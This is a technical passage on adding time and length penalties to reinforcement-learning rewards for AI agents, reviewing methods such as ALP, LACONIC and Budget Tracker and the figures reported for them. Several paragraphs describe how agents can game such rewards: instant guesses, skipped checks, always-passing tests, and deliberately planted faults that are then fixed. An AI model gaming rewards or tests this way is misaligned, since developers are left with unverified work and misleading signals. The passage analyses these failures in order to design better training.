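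Restarting from a copy of the agent saved before the time penalty was added is safer than training the hasty agent further on correctness alone. Further training may get the agent to check its work again, but it can also erase what the agent learned about time, as it did in Singh's two-stage runs.

| Symptom | Remedy to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instant wrong answers | Pay the time term only for correct answers, then shrink the completion reward | Several experiments on code speed and response length; none on the completion reward |
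| Dropped checks | Lower the penalty, or start it only after the time a careful run needs; then consider rewarding or requiring checks | Mostly arithmetic |
| Ignored budgets | Show the remaining budget at every step, then train with a deadline | Experiments with budgets in tool calls, steps and tokens |
| Slow work on easy tasks | A penalty that rises with the agent's success rate | Experiments on mathematics, in tokens |

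Gating is the best-supported of these remedies. In experiments by Chambon and colleagues, it preserved correctness, while simply adding a speed reward did not. If the agent still submits instant guesses with gating in place, the completion reward may be the cause, because the agent receives it even for a guess.

### Charging less on hard tasks

An agent that dawdles on easy tasks needs more pressure there, but a higher penalty across the board would also hit hard tasks, where extra time is most useful. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, make the penalty depend on how often the model solves the task. Their method, Adaptive Length Penalties (ALP), estimates this from the group of attempts that GRPO makes anyway:

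reward = correctness − β × N × max(p, 1/K)

Correctness is 1 or 0, N is the number of tokens in the attempt, p is the share of the group's attempts that are correct, K is the number of attempts, and β is a weight. The 1/K keeps a small penalty on tasks that no attempt solves.

This formula is a better guide for anyone copying the method than the paper's other descriptions. The abstract says the penalty scales "inversely" with the success rate, but in the formula it rises with the rate. The paper also defines N as a constant, such as the maximum length, which would penalise every attempt in a group equally and so have no effect under GRPO.

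Suppose a developer applies the formula to seconds, with β at 0.001 and ten attempts per task:

| | 9 of 10 attempts correct | 1 of 10 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per second | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Penalty for a 40-second check | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy the check must add to be worthwhile | 3.6 points | 0.4 points |

Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model for mathematical reasoning, for 100 updates. They tested it with responses capped at 4,096 tokens:

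| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81% | 80% | 2,326 | 646 |
| OlympiadBench | 47% | 51% | 3,309 | 2,107 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22% | 24% | 3,906 | 2,254 |

The savings were largest on the easiest set, as intended. Across all three sets, the trained model spent 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before training.

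The accuracy figures make the method look better than it is, though. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so the cap must have cut off many of its attempts. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model up to 32,000 tokens and measured 38.8% on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 is only half of the set in the table, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ALP might have reduced accuracy somewhat if the cap had not limited the model.

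ALP may also make the model check its work less. Phrases such as "check" and "verify" fell by two thirds, from 7.1 to 2.4 per response, while responses shrank by only about half. Xiang and colleagues think the model had been verifying more than it needed to, but they didn't make it continue from where it stopped, so nobody knows how many of the lost checks would have caught an error.

It is also unclear how much the difficulty weighting contributed. With β at 0.0000001, as in the main experiment, 4,000 tokens reduce the reward by at most 0.0004, so the penalty matters almost entirely in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If the training used standard GRPO, normalisation would cancel the penalty's weight in those groups, including the difficulty factor. Easy tasks would still get most of the pressure to use fewer tokens, because they produce most of the all-correct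 groups. But tasks that the model never solves would also get that pressure at full strength, contrary to the aim of the weighting.

This explanation fits a comparison with a model that other researchers had trained with a length penalty on correct answers only and no difficulty weighting. That model spent 4.57 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, close to ALP's 5.35. A developer who wants the formula to work as written should drop the division by the standard deviation and switch the penalty off when no attempt succeeds.

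Xiang and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and only with tokens, so it is unproven for seconds. Tools create a problem because the success rate doesn't show why a task is easy. Suppose a coding agent solves 90% of certain tasks when it runs a 290-second test suite, and would solve 75% without it. At a penalty of 0.0009 per second, running the suite subtracts 0.26 from the reward, while the extra successes add only 0.15, so the best policy is to skip it. The success rate then falls to 75%, which lowers the penalty for running the suite to 0.22. This is still more than 0.15, so the best policy is still to skip the suite.

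Some methods let a model skip reasoning on easy tasks. *TRiMS* (2026) describes one, AdaptThink, which trains a model to answer simple problems directly. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) likewise trains a single model to choose between thinking and not thinking. This all-or-nothing choice suits a model that only reasons, but an agent may still need to run the tests even when a task needs very little planning.

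### Letting training set the weight

LACONIC spares the developer from choosing a weight. The developer sets a target for the average length, and training adjusts the penalty to meet it:

reward = correctness − λ × max((L − B) / B, 0)

L is the length of the response in tokens, B is the target and λ is the multiplier. Responses within the target incur no penalty. After each batch, training updates the multiplier:

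new λ = λ + η × (average length / B − 1), clipped to the range from 0 to Λ

η is a step size and Λ a ceiling. The multiplier rises when the batch is longer than the target on average, and falls when it is shorter. In seconds, with a target of 100, η at 0.01 and λ at 0.100, a batch that averages 150 seconds raises λ to 0.105. If the next one averages 80, λ falls to 0.103. An agent that stays under the target long enough brings λ down to zero, and training then rewards only correctness.

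The ceiling on λ keeps slow correct answers from scoring below quick wrong ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues set it at B / (maximum length − B), where B is the target length. For a 100-second target and a 400-second maximum, the ceiling is one third, so a correct answer that takes the full 400 seconds scores 1 − 1/3 × 3 = 0, the same as a quick wrong answer. If λ could rise to 0.5, the slow correct answer would score −0.5, below the quick wrong one.

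They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with several targets and averaged the results over four mathematics test sets:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Correctness only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| LACONIC, target 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, target 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| LACONIC, target 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

LACONIC with a target of 2,000 tokens halved the untrained model's average response length, while average accuracy fell by less than one point. But training for correctness alone also shortened responses by a third, probably because of the 4,000-token cap during training, so LACONIC's own contribution is closer to the further reduction from 3,484 tokens to 2,462. On the hardest set, AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 38.8% to 34.8% with a target of 2,000 and to 28.1% with a target of 1,000. Every model exceeded its target in testing, where the problems were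 different and the cap was much looser.

Setting the cost to zero below the target length mattered. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues used a linear cost, (L − B) / B, which also rewards responses for being shorter than the target, the model soon collapsed into extremely short outputs. It recovered later, but its outputs ended up longer and slightly less accurate than with the clipped cost (3,281 tokens and 47.4%, against 2,119 and 48.3%). Lamb and colleagues got poor results from a ramp that also started at the limit, but its slope was fixed and too gentle, whereas LACONIC keeps raising the slope until the average length comes down.

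#### A constraint on seconds

Liu, Zhao and colleagues mention latency as a possible extension but have not tested it. The formula can easily use seconds instead of tokens, but server load then affects the multiplier. If the agent is exactly on target and the servers then run 20% slower for 100 batches, λ rises by 0.2 even though the agent hasn't changed. A simulated clock avoids this. In asynchronous training, the average has to include the slow rollouts, or λ will be too low. The ceiling formula also needs a true maximum, so the developer has to cap the time counted for a stuck tool.

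Because the constraint applies to the average time, an agent can still run a 290-second test suite on tasks that need it and save time on others. But if careful work takes 150 seconds on average and the target is 100, λ will rise until it reaches its ceiling or the agent cuts some of its work, and the formula doesn't make the agent cut waste before checks.

#### A constraint on accuracy

A developer who knows how much accuracy the product needs, but not what a second is worth, can turn the method round. The constraint is then a minimum accuracy, and the time penalty w adjusts to it:

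new w = w + η × (average accuracy − minimum accuracy), never below 0

With a minimum accuracy of 80% and η at 0.001, a batch with 84% accuracy raises the per-second penalty by 0.00004, and a batch with 76% lowers it by the same amount. The nearest published example may be Short-RL. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes it as penalising length only on correct answers or switching the penalty off when a batch's accuracy drops.

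The minimum accuracy also becomes the target. If the minimum is 80% and an agent scores 84%, the time penalty keeps rising until accuracy falls to 80%. A sensible minimum is therefore the accuracy of the comparison agent trained without a time term, or one percentage point below it.

Measured accuracy is also noisy. In a batch of 128 tasks with a true success rate of 80%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 3.5 points, so the update should use an average over many batches. If possible, the developer should set separate accuracy minimums for easy and hard tasks.

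### Paying for checks, or requiring them

A developer could also reward checks directly. No published experiment seems to have combined such a reward with a penalty on elapsed time, so the arguments for and against it are theoretical.

Suppose the reward adds 0.05 for every test the agent runs and subtracts 0.001 for every second. An empty test that takes one second then earns 0.049, and ten of them earn almost half as much as a correct answer. Srinivasan's small agent learned to do much the same thing when it got a bonus for useful tool calls.

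Requiring the agent to run a test after its last edit prevents repetitive testing but not meaningless testing. The agent can write a test that always passes, or run the real tests and submit its work even though they fail. A minimum number of tool calls is even easier to satisfy, because rereading a file counts as a call.

Rewarding only the checks that lead to a correction gives the agent an incentive to make mistakes. It can write a faulty draft on purpose, then correct it to collect the reward.

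A check is harder to fake if the training software evaluates it. When an agent writes its own tests, the software can run them on a working program and on a deliberately broken copy, and reward only tests that pass on the first and fail on the second. An empty test passes on both, so it gets no reward. This takes extra computing time, and the agent may learn to detect only the kinds of fault that the developer plants.

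Another option is to stop the clock for one run of the test suite after the agent's last edit, provided the agent can't edit the suite. A 40-second run then no longer reduces the reward by 0.04, and in a group where every rollout is correct, the one that ran the tests is no longer penalised for it. But the agent has no reason to skip the suite when running it is useless, and users still wait for it to finish.

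If the tests are nearly always worth running, the software can run them after every submission and return any failures to the agent. The agent then doesn't decide whether to run them, so training can't teach it to decide badly.

However, a fixed rule can waste time. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, trained Qwen3-8B to read data files whose format it had to work out. The reward shrank with every test of the format and every attempt to run code. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always tested the format first, even when a test reduced the reward more than running the code did. The agent ran these tests before it had any result to check, but they show that an agent can learn to test out of habit, without weighing what each test is worth.

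### Showing the agent its remaining budget

Developers can also save time without adding a time term to the agent's reward. The simplest way is to show the agent how much of its budget is left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Budget Tracker, a small add-on that requires no training. It gives the agent brief advice at the start on how to use its budget and, after every tool response, shows the number of calls used and remaining.

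The largest gain came on SWE-bench Verified. With a limit of 50 tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 36.8% of the bugs without the tracker and 55.4% with it, and used about 46 calls per task either way. Without the tracker, the agent probably often hit the limit before submitting anything. With a limit of 70, the gain was smaller, from 63.0% to 70.0%.

A visible budget doesn't necessarily make an agent faster. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of ten calls per tool got 10.3% right without the tracker and 12.8% with it. But with the tracker it also made more searches (8.5 per question instead of 7.9) and cost more (6.8 cents instead of 5.2). The tracker saved money only in comparison with a looser limit. Without it, the agent needed a limit of 100 calls per tool to reach 12.6%, which cost 9.9 cents.

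The same work includes a remedy for premature stopping. When the agent proposed an answer, it received a message that budget remained, with a request to consult other sources. This improved the ordinary agent up to a plateau, and the agent with the tracker kept improving beyond it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also built a larger system that tests each proposed answer against the conditions in the question, then decides whether to accept it, continue or try another approach. Without this step, accuracy fell from 18.7% to 15.4% on BrowseComp and by only about one point on two smaller sets of questions, where the drop could be due to chance. This is rare direct evidence that checking answers helps an agent, but removing the step also removed the decision about what to do next, so the lost checks may not explain the whole drop.

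All these budgets count tool calls, so an agent could stay within them and still spend ten minutes thinking. The models also had no training under a time penalty, and an agent that has learned to hurry may not slow down even when told it has time left.

### Estimating costs before acting

An agent can weigh a check properly only if it has some idea of how likely the check is to help. Ding and colleagues supply that estimate in the prompt. In one of their tasks, the agent can answer a factual question from memory or search first, and searching multiplies the reward by a discount γ. It should search when

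γ × chance of being right after searching ≥ chance of being right from memory

If γ is 0.5 and searching gives a 58% chance of a correct answer, the search is worth 0.29. The agent should search if it has a 20% chance of being right from memory, but not if it has a 40% chance.

The model's confidence was a poor guide to its chance of being right. Ding and colleagues adjusted the confidence with a curve fitted to other questions, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. In a guessing game where the agent could give up some of its reward to look inside boxes, Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of cases when it was given the odds and 23% when it wasn't.

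The gains on more realistic tasks were small. With the estimates, the untrained model's average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293 on factual questions and from 0.229 to 0.240 on the file-reading task, where accuracy fell from 95.8% to 94.5%. After training on the file-reading task, the model's reward was 0.268 with the estimates and 0.259 without them. The agent also no longer tested the format first every time. That training included a penalty in the reward, so only the untrained model's results show the effect of the estimates alone.

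To account for elapsed time, the prompt would need to state how long a check is likely to take as well as how likely it is to find an error. Logs are a better source for these durations than the agent's own estimates, because agents forecast their run times poorly. Ding and colleagues used one 8-billion-parameter model and applied discounts per action rather than per second.

### A separate policy that allots time

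A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and train a small second model to set how long the agent thinks. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, did this for five games in which thinking takes up game time. The player was a planning program in the style of AlphaZero, which searches through future moves and plays better the longer it searches. They trained the planner, froze it, and then trained a small network to set the search time for each position. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, quick default moves kept the game going while the planner searched.

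The small network learned from the results of the games, with no separate penalty for time. Thinking too long already led to worse results, because the ghosts kept moving and the blocks kept falling.

| Game | Best fixed thinking time | Learned thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, score | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris, score | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake, score | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex, expected result | 0.43 | 0.58 |
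| Speed Go, expected result | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, every option allowed the same amount of search per frame, so the gain came from choosing *when* to search for longer. In Tetris, the network chose the shortest search almost only on nearly empty boards and longer searches on crowded ones. Choosing the search time at random did worse than any fixed time. The results held when the game and the planner ran on separate processors in real time.

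The method depends on conditions that most language-model agents lack. The planner had a perfect simulator of each game, and the researchers set the few available thinking times by hand. A coding task also doesn't get worse while the agent thinks, so a network that allots time to a coding agent would need a time penalty in its own reward. The network could then learn to allot too little time for the tests, just as the agent could learn to skip them. However, the developer could correct the mistake by retraining only the small network and leaving the agent unchanged.
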